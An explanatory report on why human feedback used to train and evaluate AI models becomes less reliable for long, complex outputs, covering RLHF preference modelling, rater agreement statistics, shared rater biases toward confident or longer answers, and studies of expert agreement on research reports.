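# Why human feedback becomes less reliable as AI tasks grow longer and more complex

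## What is human feedback, and what would it mean for it to degrade?

Human feedback, in AI development, is people's judgment of a model's output, such as which of two answers is better, whether a summary contains a mistake, or whether a program does what its user wanted. Developers use these judgments to train models and to evaluate them. Both uses assume that the person judging can tell good work from bad. That assumption is much safer for a short chat reply than for a forty-page report, or for a change to a large program that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools, step after step) spent hours making.

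Some of these people are raters, who are crowd workers or experts paid for their judgments. Others use a model for their own purposes, and their votes, ratings, edits and approvals are called user feedback.

### How judgments become training

The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would score a new output. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. People don't read most of the answers in this last step. The reward model scores them instead, and the raters' mistakes carry over into its scores.

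Human feedback usually takes the form of preference comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers favor comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the rater picks the one that is less wrong.

To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

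P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A gap of 1.1 points raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 75%, and a gap of 3 points raises it to 95%. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, the training penalty is −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point below, the penalty is 1.31. Training lowers the average penalty over many thousands of comparisons, so the scores come to match the raters' choices more closely.

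If 55% of raters prefer A, the formula puts the gap at 0.2, a near tie. On hard tasks, that split could mean that the answers are about equally good, or that one is far better and most raters can't see it. The comparisons alone don't show which is true. A workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, proposes adjusting the formula for how well a given rater's choices can be expected to match that rater's true preferences. It attributes the mismatch to gaps in knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases. In its tests, the adjustment produced preference models that gave more weight to factual accuracy. However, the adjustment requires an estimate of the rater's reliability, which is hard to get when the work is long.

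RLHF is now one part of a larger training process. Developers also train models on tasks that a program can check automatically, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and use AI raters (models that judge other models' outputs) for much of the rest. According to Lambert, a human preference judgment costs a dollar or more and an AI rater's costs less than a cent, but leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset.

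Human judgments matter outside training too. Public leaderboards rank models by users' votes between anonymous answers, products collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people supply the reference answers in many benchmarks. An agent may also ask its user to approve an action before taking it. Only one person makes that decision, so a mistaken approval leads directly to the action instead of being averaged out by other people's judgments.

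### Agreement and accuracy

A rater's accuracy is how often their judgment matches a known correct answer. For long or difficult work, often nobody knows the correct answer, so studies tend to report agreement instead, which is how often two raters give the same judgment.

Raw agreement flatters raters, because two people who guess will coincide some of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives as

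κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters each review 100 reports, accepting 90 and rejecting 10 as flawed. They both accept 84 and both reject 4, so they agree on 88% of the reports. But two people who each accepted 90% of reports at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so it is only (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. If each rater had accepted half of the reports, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. Researchers call this sensitivity to lopsided labels the kappa paradox, and it affects any review where most of the work looks fine. Kappas from two studies with different mixes of good and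 bad work therefore cannot be compared directly.

Even when corrected for chance, agreement between raters does not measure accuracy. If two raters accept every confidently written report and reject every hesitant one, their kappa is a perfect 1, whether or not the reports are correct. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods, notes that raters may all agree on a judgment and all be mistaken. James adds that tight deadlines push raters toward superficial judgments, which can raise agreement without improving accuracy.

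Low agreement is also ambiguous. People may differ on matters of taste or values without anyone being wrong, and then there is no single standard for judging accuracy. A long report usually mixes questions that have one answer, such as whether a sales figure on page 12 is right, with questions that don't, such as whether the tone suits the board.

### Noise and bias

The obvious way to correct for raters' errors is to add more raters. How well this works depends on whether their errors are independent or shared.

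Noise is random error that differs from one rater to the next. Suppose each rater is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right if all three are right (42% of the time) or if exactly two are (another 42%), so about 84% of the time. A majority of five is right about 90% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 97%. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its conditions: there are two options, and voters are equally competent, vote independently, and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Under these conditions, accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If raters are right only 45% of the time, a majority of five is right about 41% of the time, and adding more raters lowers accuracy further.

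Bias is error that raters share. Suppose raters have the same average accuracy of 75%, but they are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the items and only 15% of the time on the rest. Those remaining items contain a plausible mistake that most people miss. A majority vote of five raters now gets about 80% of the items right instead of 90%, and a majority vote of five thousand also gets about 80%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a group grows, its error rate settles at the share of cases in which shared circumstances push its members' accuracy below chance.

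Real raters can be a lot like the invented ones. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers check single sentences. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes of about 5.5 ratings on average were right only 80.6% of the time. If the raters' errors had been independent, the majority votes would have been right about 90% of the time.

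A common summary of shared error is the effective number of independent raters, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied this formula to ten AI raters with an average correlation of 0.21 and found them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three stronger models from different companies, each more than 90% accurate, had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4. The same formula applies to human raters. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand raters are equivalent to only about ten. The effective number describes how much independent evidence the votes contain but does not predict how often the majority is right. Correlated errors slow the group's progress toward the right answer but don't stop it, as long as they never push the group's accuracy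 below chance.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) traces a rater's errors to the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendencies, and momentary lapses such as those from fatigue or distraction. Lapses average out over many ratings, and so do personal tendencies if the raters have different ones. Raters share the errors that come from the item's difficulty, because they all face the same obstacle, so those errors remain after averaging. The paper notes that longer texts and dense technical content tend to produce more errors.

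The style of an answer can also mislead raters in the same direction. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), models of that period wrote answers in assertive or cautious tones, and crowd workers marked the factual errors. Judged against the authors' own careful annotations, the crowd workers missed more errors when the tone was assertive. Hiring more crowd workers would have repeated this mistake, not corrected it.

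Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is high in noise and low in bias, while AI feedback is low in noise and high in bias. This seems reasonable for short answers that raters can check, but it is much less obviously true of work they can't check.

### The price of noise

Paying for more labels can offset noise, but the number needed rises steeply as accuracy falls toward chance. Let p be the accuracy of each label on a question with two possible answers, and keep a tally that adds 1 for each correct label and subtracts 1 for each wrong one. On average, n labels move the tally toward the truth by n(2p − 1), while its random scatter grows only with the square root of n. Keeping the same ratio of signal to scatter therefore requires n to grow in proportion to 1/(2p − 1)².

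Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, proved a version of this for crowd work. They defined a crowd's quality as the average of (2p − 1)² over its members, and showed that the number of labels needed per task grows as one over that quality. The rule carries over to training on preferences. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. When a fraction ε of the comparison labels are flipped at random, their bound on the trained model's shortfall grows as 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Holding the bound steady therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which equals 1/(2p − 1)² when p = 1 − ε.

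If the two answers are equally common and errors are independent, Cohen's kappa between two such raters also equals (2p − 1)². The values in the table follow from this formula.

| Accuracy of each rater | Two raters agree | Cohen's kappa | Labels needed, relative to perfect raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 75% | 62.5% | 0.25 | 4 times |
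| 65% | 54.5% | 0.09 | 11 times |
| 55% | 50.5% | 0.01 | 100 times |

A fall in accuracy from 75% to 55% thus multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 25. At a dollar each, a set that cost $10,000 would now cost $250,000. Longer tasks also make each comparison more expensive. If each one takes ten times as long to make, the same information costs 250 times as much.

These figures are rough because they assume that labels flip at random and at the same rate everywhere, which isn't true of real raters. The more serious limit is that the calculation covers only random errors. When raters share errors, agreement can rise while accuracy falls, and extra labels then make a developer more confident in the wrong answer. Feedback can therefore degrade because raters become less accurate, which extra labels can offset, or because their errors become more alike.

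### Four meanings of "longer and more complex"

The phrase covers at least four properties of a task, and evidence about one of them may say little about another.

The simplest way a task can grow is in the length of its output. A directory of two hundred restaurants is long, but each entry takes a minute to verify and requires no special knowledge. Length makes feedback less reliable mainly when the rater has to give a single verdict on the whole output, because they must then either check everything or check a sample and hope the rest is correct.

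Tasks also differ in how many steps they take. An agent's trajectory is the record of its actions, and it may contain eighty of them even if the agent's final report is one sentence saying that all is well. A rater can judge only the final result (outcome feedback) or the separate steps (process feedback). When the result is good, outcome feedback can miss a bad step, such as deleting a backup that nobody has needed yet.

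The human time needed to check the work also matters, and it can differ from the time needed to do it. A finished sudoku takes far less time to check than to solve, while a one-line historical claim may take an afternoon in an archive to verify. Jain and colleagues had raters judge single sentences because trustworthy reference labels were easier to collect for sentences than for whole answers. Even so, the raters judged only about 25 sentences an hour.

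A lack of expertise can stop someone from judging a task that is otherwise easy. A reader who doesn't know the mathematics cannot judge even a three-line proof, however much time they have. Chew and colleagues give the example of a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, which the rater with medical knowledge labels correctly on both occasions and the other rater labels incorrectly on both. They class this as a difference between raters, which is right for a mixed group, but if none of the raters has the knowledge, it becomes a bias they all share.

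These problems need different remedies. A developer can split a long output into pieces, have raters inspect the steps of a trajectory, or pay for more hours, but none of these gives raters knowledge they lack.

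## Why does long or complex work take more than a rater can give?

Pay usually determines how long a rater can spend on a judgment, however long the work is. In their study of assertive tone, Hosking and colleagues paid crowd workers £0.60 to check two answers for seven kinds of error, and told them to look up the facts on Wikipedia or Google. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so workers typically spent less than three minutes on the pair. Three minutes may be enough for two product descriptions, but a forty-page report might have 800 sentences. At the 25 sentences an hour that Jain and colleagues' raters managed, checking it would take 32 hours. In practice, raters check a little of it and form an impression of the rest.

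### Ten checks, whatever the length

Suppose a rater has time to check ten claims and recognises a false claim 80% of the time when checking it. If an answer makes ten claims and one is false, the rater has an 80% chance of catching it. If a report makes 100 claims and one is false, the same rater, checking ten at random, has only an 8% chance of catching it. The rater is no less skilled, but has only a one in ten chance of checking the false claim at all.

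If ten of the 100 claims are false, the rater finds at least one of them about 58% of the time. So the rater can still find a fault in a bad report, which is useful for deciding whether to trust the report at all.

Ranking two long reports is much harder. Suppose each makes 100 claims, with ten false in one report and five in the other, and the rater checks ten claims in each. The rater catches more errors in the worse report 43% of the time, more in the better report 17% of the time, and equal numbers (usually none) the other 40%. If they toss a coin after a tie, they pick the better report 63.4% of the time. With time to check all 200 claims, they would pick it 99% of the time. A developer would need about 14 times as many of these hurried comparisons as of perfect ones, by the rule for noisy labels in the previous section.

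The rater in the example also never mistakes a true claim for a false one, but real people sometimes do. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI explanation that defended a moral judgment about a picture and a short scenario. Among those whose explanation contained no error, 15.5% still reported one.

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Findeis, Weers and colleagues gave raters a task close to the ranking task. They generated pairs of long factual answers and planted errors in one answer of each pair. Non-expert raters called 18% of the pairs ties and chose the right answer in 76.8% of the others. If we count each tie as a random guess, the raters were right about 72% of the time.

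Ranking can work well in other conditions. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people judged outputs with a known order of quality, either by comparing them or by scoring them against expert-written criteria. The order from comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true order, against 0.15 for the order from scores. A comparison took under two minutes, while scoring took nearly five. The better output won only 67% of the comparisons, but averaging removed most of the error. Ranking probably works better when one text is better throughout, because any paragraph then gives a hint of the difference. If the difference is five false claims in 100, a rater could read most of the paragraphs without seeing any sign of it.

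### Raters skip the same parts

The 8% would matter less if each rater checked a separate random sample of ten claims. Ten such raters would together catch the single false claim about 57% of the time, compared with about 10% if they all checked the same ten claims.

Raters seem to read overlapping parts of an answer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers, so that 300 crowd workers had to move a mouse over the words to read them. Although the answers averaged fewer than 150 words, the raters skipped more and more words toward the end, especially in the answer they went on to reject. Pairs of raters who agreed had read 58% of the words and pairs who disagreed had read 57%, so agreement did not indicate how much the raters had read.

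Stopping early is often sensible, since the first two lines can be enough to reveal a bad answer, and having to unblur each word may have encouraged raters to skip text. But if raters read long reports the same way, a mistake on page 35 is in the part they all read least, and adding more raters won't remove an error they share.

### Errors that depend on distant parts

The errors discussed so far are single false claims, which a rater can find by checking each claim. Many faults in long work, however, are conflicts between parts that are each fine on their own. For example, a project plan may assume twelve staff on page 3 but set a timetable on page 31 that needs twenty. A report with ten claims has 45 pairs of claims that could conflict, and a report with 100 has 4,950. A rater who checks ten of the 100 claims at random has less than a 1% chance of picking both claims in a given contradiction.

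People are reasonably good at noticing a contradiction when the conflicting statements are close together. Park and colleagues planted contradictions in some of their explanations, which were short enough to hold in mind at once, and 69% of the people who saw a contradiction reported an error.

Raters can be shown excerpts instead of the whole work, but the size of the excerpt was already a problem in early work on learning from human comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two video clips showed better behavior. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the average answer took three to five. When clips were very short, raters needed a while to work out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew roughly linearly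 with the length of the clip, so the researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range. The system learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame.

Using short clips was a compromise between context and rating time, and it didn't always work. In the game Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The method also scores a clip as the sum of the scores of its moments, so a comparison can't account for a mistake whose harm appears after the clip ends. Most mistakes in a robot's gait show up within two seconds, but the choice of data in week one of a research project may spoil a conclusion in week six, and no short excerpt contains both.

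### Missing knowledge and missing evidence

More time helps little if the rater doesn't know the subject. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to judge, from a model's explanations, how likely its answers to exam and trivia questions were to be right. Participants rated a right answer above a wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the exam questions they could also overrule the model, and when they did, accuracy on those questions fell from 39% to 33%. The models were weak by today's standards, but the study measured how well people judge answers when they have little besides the explanation to go on.

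Sometimes even an expert can't judge work because the relevant evidence isn't visible. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalize large torques (turning forces at the joints), but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a person watching a video can't see torque. They could do this because they controlled the task. A developer who needs a market analysis can't drop the requirement that the interviews behind it took place, even though a rater who reads only the finished analysis has no way to check.

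Omissions are a milder version of the same problem. When Park and colleagues deleted a necessary step from an explanation, only 39% of readers reported an error, compared with 69% for contradictions and 66% for invented details. The gap is wider than it looks, because 15.5% reported errors in sound explanations. Some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. But to notice an omission, a reader also has to know what should have been there, whereas a contradiction or invented detail is on the page.

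### Fatigue and shifting standards

Fatigue is the most intuitive cause but the least well documented. Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and tiredness may explain why their human raters did worse than AI raters with web search, but they measured neither. Psychologists have long studied how attention lapses when people watch a display for rare signals, and how operators come to rely too much on a machine that is usually right (automation complacency). Neither task is much like following an argument through forty pages, so we can't use those results to estimate how fast a rater's accuracy falls.

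*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) offers a closer comparison. In this study, people checked claims with explanations from a model, retrieved passages, or both. When they were wrong, they were still fairly confident, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.099), though harder claims may take longer. This looks like overreliance, but these results don't measure whether people check less as their trust grows.

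There is better evidence that raters' standards change. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. People needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Some added rules when they met a new kind of bad output. Others loosened existing rules, for example by requiring most, rather than all, of the entities in an answer to be proper nouns. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), both experts and lay users revised their criteria after seeing outputs, and the new criteria tended to be about formatting and readability.

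Raters' standards can change as they work. Some of this change is learning, and the later standard may be better, but the same work can still get a different verdict on a different day. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labeled whether a stock contrast in the wording of research papers was annoying. One of them applied the label to 5.6% of recent items in a first batch and 10.0% in a second, on different days. The rate was flat within each batch, which suggests a changed standard more than gradual tiring.

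Raters are less consistent over time when the difference between two answers is small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They chose the same answer in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Changing to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent, so even 58.6% is better than random choice. These people could read both chat answers side by side. A rater who reads one long report on Monday and another on Thursday has to remember the standard they applied to the first, and none of these studies measured how well people do that.

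### What raters go by when they can't check

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical users, and 92% said they judge outputs by correctness. But a rater who can't tell whether an output is correct still has to give an answer, and will use whatever is visible, such as its style.

Confidence is one such cue. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers miss more errors when the tone is assertive, and the table gives their numbers. They set the tone by giving the models instructions that the crowd workers couldn't see. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

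| Tone of the answers | Crowd workers reported factual errors in | The authors found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers got the order backwards, finding the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. The cautious answers were probably more accurate because they were shorter and claimed less. The authors checked a few dozen answers per tone and knew what they were looking for, so their exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap in the assertive row is too large for these limitations to explain.

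A later experiment found a smaller effect in the same direction. Park and colleagues varied the tone of explanations by swapping words such as "perhaps" and "definitely". People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations and 40.5% of the confident ones. These averages appear to include explanations with no planted error, so the confident tone may also have reduced false alarms. The confident tone didn't make people agree with the explanations more or say they trusted them more.

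Length has a similar effect. Steyvers and colleagues compared full explanations with a single sentence stating the model's answer and confidence. People trusted the answers with longer explanations more, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in blind comparisons of models' answers. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. Voters also favored bulleted lists.

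Some of those voters were surely right to prefer the longer answer, since several of the losing models gave very short answers and a fuller one is often more useful. Citations are a clearer test, because a citation that doesn't support its claim doesn't help the reader. In *Search Arena* (2025), irrelevant citations raised an answer's chance of winning almost as much as supporting ones did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29).

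Researchers judging answers in their own field did better. In *SciArena* (2025), they favored citations that supported the claim, and length swayed them less than half as much as it swayed users in *Search Arena*. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of the researchers' choices and found no significant preference for length after accounting for differences in content, and a slight preference for fewer citations. Length did matter in a second, much smaller set of 169 comparisons. People seem to rely less on surface cues when they know enough to judge the content.

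A rater's general impression of an answer can also affect their judgment of qualities it has no bearing on. Hosking and colleagues gave raters some answers that belonged to a different question. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also wrongly marked them as less factual.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Much of the case for human feedback rests on the idea that people can recognize good work they couldn't produce. Christiano and colleagues gave this as a reason for their method. For example, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. That person didn't need to know how to move the robot's joints, because anyone can see whether it has landed on its foot.

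Longer work can take little extra human effort to check when the standard is fixed before the work begins and a machine does the checking. The clearest case is a mathematical proof written for a proof checker, a program that tests every step against the rules of logic. A thousand-page proof then takes a person hardly more effort to check than a one-page proof, though they still have to confirm that the theorem, as stated, is the one they wanted. A test suite does something similar for software, but only for the cases somebody thought to include.

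Without a machine to check the work, the time a rater needs depends heavily on what the work claims. A completed sudoku is quick to check, but checking that the puzzle has no other solution means searching for one. Similarly, a reader can check a literature review's claim that a particular trial found a benefit by reading one paper. If the review claims that no trial has found a benefit, any paper it doesn't cite could contradict it. To be confident that nothing is missing, the reader would have to repeat the search, which was most of the original work.

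Checking work can also take more time than a rater has, even when it is much faster than doing the work. If a review took 200 hours to write and takes 20 to check, a rater with one hour has only a twentieth of the time needed.

A strategy is even harder to judge, because the evidence that would show how good it is doesn't exist yet. A rater can still find faults, such as a budget that doesn't add up or a competitor the plan ignores, more easily than they could write the plan. But to judge whether it is the best plan available, they have to work out what the alternatives are and how each would turn out. Even waiting for the result may not help, because if a company follows the plan and sales rise, they might have risen more under a plan it rejected.

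## Do raters agree less on long and complex outputs?

Two raters of a long report should often disagree if they check different parts of it and their standards shift from day to day. Published results seem to support this. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100. The answers averaged 130 characters, a sentence or two, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts compared pairs of full research reports, and two experts reached the same verdict on only 55% of the pairs.

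The two studies differ in nearly everything else besides length, so length may not explain the difference in agreement. Tiwari's answers all came from the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A model that weak probably gives a few right answers and a lot of nonsense, which people can easily agree about. The two studies' numbers also measure different things. Two people can give a hundred answers nearly the same scores and still disagree about which of the best two is better.

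### Five experts and 200 questions

Hwang and colleagues studied a benchmark for deep-research systems, which are agents that search the scientific literature and write a report with citations. They hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, at an average of $31 an hour. For each of 200 computer science questions, two experts each read the same three reports, which came from three of six systems, and ranked them by overall quality, with ties allowed. Reading and ranking them took each expert 45 to 50 minutes. The researchers split each ranking into three pairwise comparisons, which gave them two expert judgments on each of 600 pairs.

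Agreement of 55% could be mediocre or terrible, depending on how often the experts declared ties. If they used all three verdicts (first better, second better, tie) equally often, they would agree a third of the time by chance, and 55% would give a kappa of about 0.33. If they almost never declared a tie, chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa only about 0.1.

Ties also affect the 55%, because the researchers counted it as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. They report that giving these cases half credit would raise agreement to 82.9%, but that can't be right, because half credit would raise 55% to only 77.5% even if every disagreement involved a tie. Full credit could produce 82.9%, which would mean the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs. Most of their disagreements would then have been about whether two reports differed enough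 to pick a winner, which is much less serious than picking opposite winners.

The paper's most useful finding is about how close the reports were in quality. The researchers recalculated agreement for smaller sets of systems.

| Systems compared | Two experts agree |
|---|---|
| One strong, one weak | 73.1% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% |
| All six | 55.0% |
| The three best | 57.0% |
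| The two best | 55.3% |

Every row comes from the same experts judging reports on the same set of questions. The comparison is slightly circular because the researchers based their measure of quality on the experts' own rankings. Still, the top and bottom rows differ by 18 points even though the task is the same, which is a reason not to attribute the 55% simply to length. This could also be a problem for training, because developers who collect preference comparisons usually draw both answers from the same model or closely related ones, so their pairs are more like those in the bottom row than the top one.

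Hwang and colleagues think the number of systems also matters, but their own figures give this little support, since agreement was 57% for the three best systems and 55% for all six. The other benchmarks of this kind that they list don't support it either. OpenScholar, with three systems, reports 68% agreement between experts. DeepResearch Bench, with four, reports 68.4%, and ResearchQA, with three, reports 84%. DeepResearchGym compared the most systems, seven, and reports a kappa of 0.87, which would mean raw agreement of about 93% if there were two equally common verdicts.

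In all of these benchmarks, people compare long answers with citations, so long answers don't necessarily make raters disagree. But the benchmarks differ in the systems compared and in how ties are counted, and the table above shows how much the choice of systems alone can change agreement. We can't tell from these figures which group of experts was the most reliable.

### Ranking systems and judging single reports

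The 55% figure applies to single pairs of reports. Ranking the systems that wrote them takes much less agreement, because random errors average out over many comparisons. If an expert prefers the better system's report only 60% of the time, that system still wins a majority of 100 independent comparisons about 97% of the time.

Hwang and colleagues found that the benchmark's AI rater agreed with the experts' preferences more closely on the ranking of systems than on single reports. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Tau was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for single reports. On the pairs where both experts agreed, it rose to 0.60 for systems and 0.36 for single reports.

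Much of the disagreement between the experts and the AI rater came from one system, Elicit. The experts ranked its reports lower than the AI rater did, possibly because Elicit's reports suffered when the researchers put every report into the same layout. Without Elicit, tau for the systems rose to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the pairs where the experts agreed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because five systems make only ten pairs. But it still shows that people who often disagree about single reports can produce a usable ranking of systems.

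Two other settings matched experts to questions more closely. In the near-expert setting, four experts each judged five questions they had picked as close to their own field. In the deep-expert setting, five experts each wrote five new questions about topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. The experts also rated separate qualities, such as coverage and citations, which increased the time needed for each set of three reports to 90 minutes.

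Only one expert judged each question, so the results can't show whether these experts agreed with each other more. They show instead how often the AI rater matched people's overall preferences. It matched near-experts on 65.0% of pairs and deep experts on 57.3%, compared with 51.6% when the researchers had assigned questions at random. Hwang and colleagues infer that the AI rater can stand in for a general researcher better than for a specialist. That may be true, but with 60 near-expert pairs and 75 deep-expert pairs, chance could easily produce a gap of about eight points.

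### Longer prompts, longer answers

A small study by Itzhak and colleagues comes closer to comparing short work with long. Six graduate students compared pairs of answers to programming problems from the viewpoint of a described user, either a novice or an advanced developer. Some prompts came unchanged from a benchmark, while the researchers had rewritten others to include the user's needs, which made the prompts longer and tended to make the answers longer too. On the original prompts, two students agreed on which answer was better 94.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. On the rewritten prompts, they agreed 40.0% of the time, with a kappa of −0.17, slightly worse than chance.

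This is the largest drop in any of these studies, but it also has the weakest evidence. The 40% rests on 24 cases in which two students judged the same personalized item. Most items went to two students, but two items went to all six, and one of those must account for 15 of the 24 cases. A single confusing pair of answers could therefore have produced most of the result. The 94.4% probably overstates agreement, because the researchers had first removed pairs with very long answers and pairs on which AI raters disagreed. They call the personalized result inconclusive, which seems right.

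The students' own accounts are more informative than the percentage. They described the work as difficult and exhausting. Several said they skimmed especially long answers and relied on rules of thumb. Some couldn't tell whether an answer met a technical request, such as one for a particular kind of complexity analysis, because they didn't share or fully understand the preference behind it. Length was only part of the problem, because the personalized prompts also added requirements that the students had to weigh on someone else's behalf.

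### Asking a smaller question

Raters might agree more if each judgment covered less text. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested this on summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. The summaries averaged a little over 200 words, and the paper counts any summary of at least 150 words as long. In one method, three people each rated how faithful a whole summary was to its source. In the other, three people each marked every clause as supported or unsupported, and each person's score was the share they marked as supported. The table gives the typical spread (standard deviation) between the three people's scores on a 100-point scale.

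| Summaries of | Whole-summary ratings | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The clause method produces more consistent scores in every comparison, but part of its advantage comes from how the ratings were designed and collected. People rating a whole summary have to decide what 70 out of 100 means, while people marking clauses only answer yes or no. Averaging many of those answers also lets individual mistakes cancel out. For the stories, where the gap is largest, the whole-summary ratings came from an earlier study with different raters. The table shows that smaller questions produce more consistent scores, but it doesn't show what happens as a text gets longer, because the summaries stayed the same.

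In an analysis that bears more directly on length, Krishna and colleagues imitated raters with less time by keeping only a random part of each person's clause judgments, with a different part for each person. With half the clauses, the spread between raters grew by 30% to 40%. On the biomedical summaries, when each rater covered 30% of the clauses or fewer, their scores varied more than the whole-summary ratings did. The raters disagreed more because their scores covered different parts of the same text, not because they had become more careless or less skilled.

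A simple calculation suggests how this kind of disagreement grows with length. Suppose 10% of a report's claims are false, and each rater checks ten randomly chosen claims without error and gives the percentage that were false. If the report has only ten claims, every rater gives 10%. With 20 claims, their figures have a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points. The standard deviation rises to 9.0 points with 100 claims and never exceeds 9.5, however long the report is.

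Most of the disagreement therefore appears by the time the report is twice as long as the rater can check. After that, agreement barely falls, even though each rater misses more and more of the errors. A developer who tracked only agreement would conclude that reports of 20 claims and 2,000 claims were about equally hard to judge.

Agreement can be a decent guide to accuracy when the question is small and has a definite answer. Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 clauses and left 50 others unchanged. Raters working without hints judged 93% of the clauses correctly, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.71. If each rater is right with probability p = 0.93 and their errors are independent, the formula (2p − 1)² predicts a kappa of 0.74, close to the measured value. Researchers can't run the same check on a verdict such as "this is the better report" until they decide what makes a report better.

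### Experts who agree about complicated answers

There is also good evidence that experts can agree about hard material. In *DEEPREPOQA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2026), three experts scored 360 answers to questions about large software projects. Many of these questions can only be answered by following the code through several files. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that handles numerical scores and any number of raters. Alpha was 0.84 for the overall score and above 0.82 for each of correctness, completeness, relevance and reasoning.

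Raters can evidently agree despite this kind of complexity. The result is weaker evidence about length, since more than half of the answers had fewer than 100 words and only 31% had more than 300. Peng and colleagues don't report alpha separately for short and long answers, but they do report the correlation between the experts' average score and the average from three AI raters, which was 0.98 for answers under 100 words and 0.92 for answers over 300.

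That is a small drop in agreement between experts and AI raters, not among people. Either the experts or the AI raters may have become less consistent on long answers. The long answers may also have been more alike in quality, since correlations tend to shrink when scores are close together.

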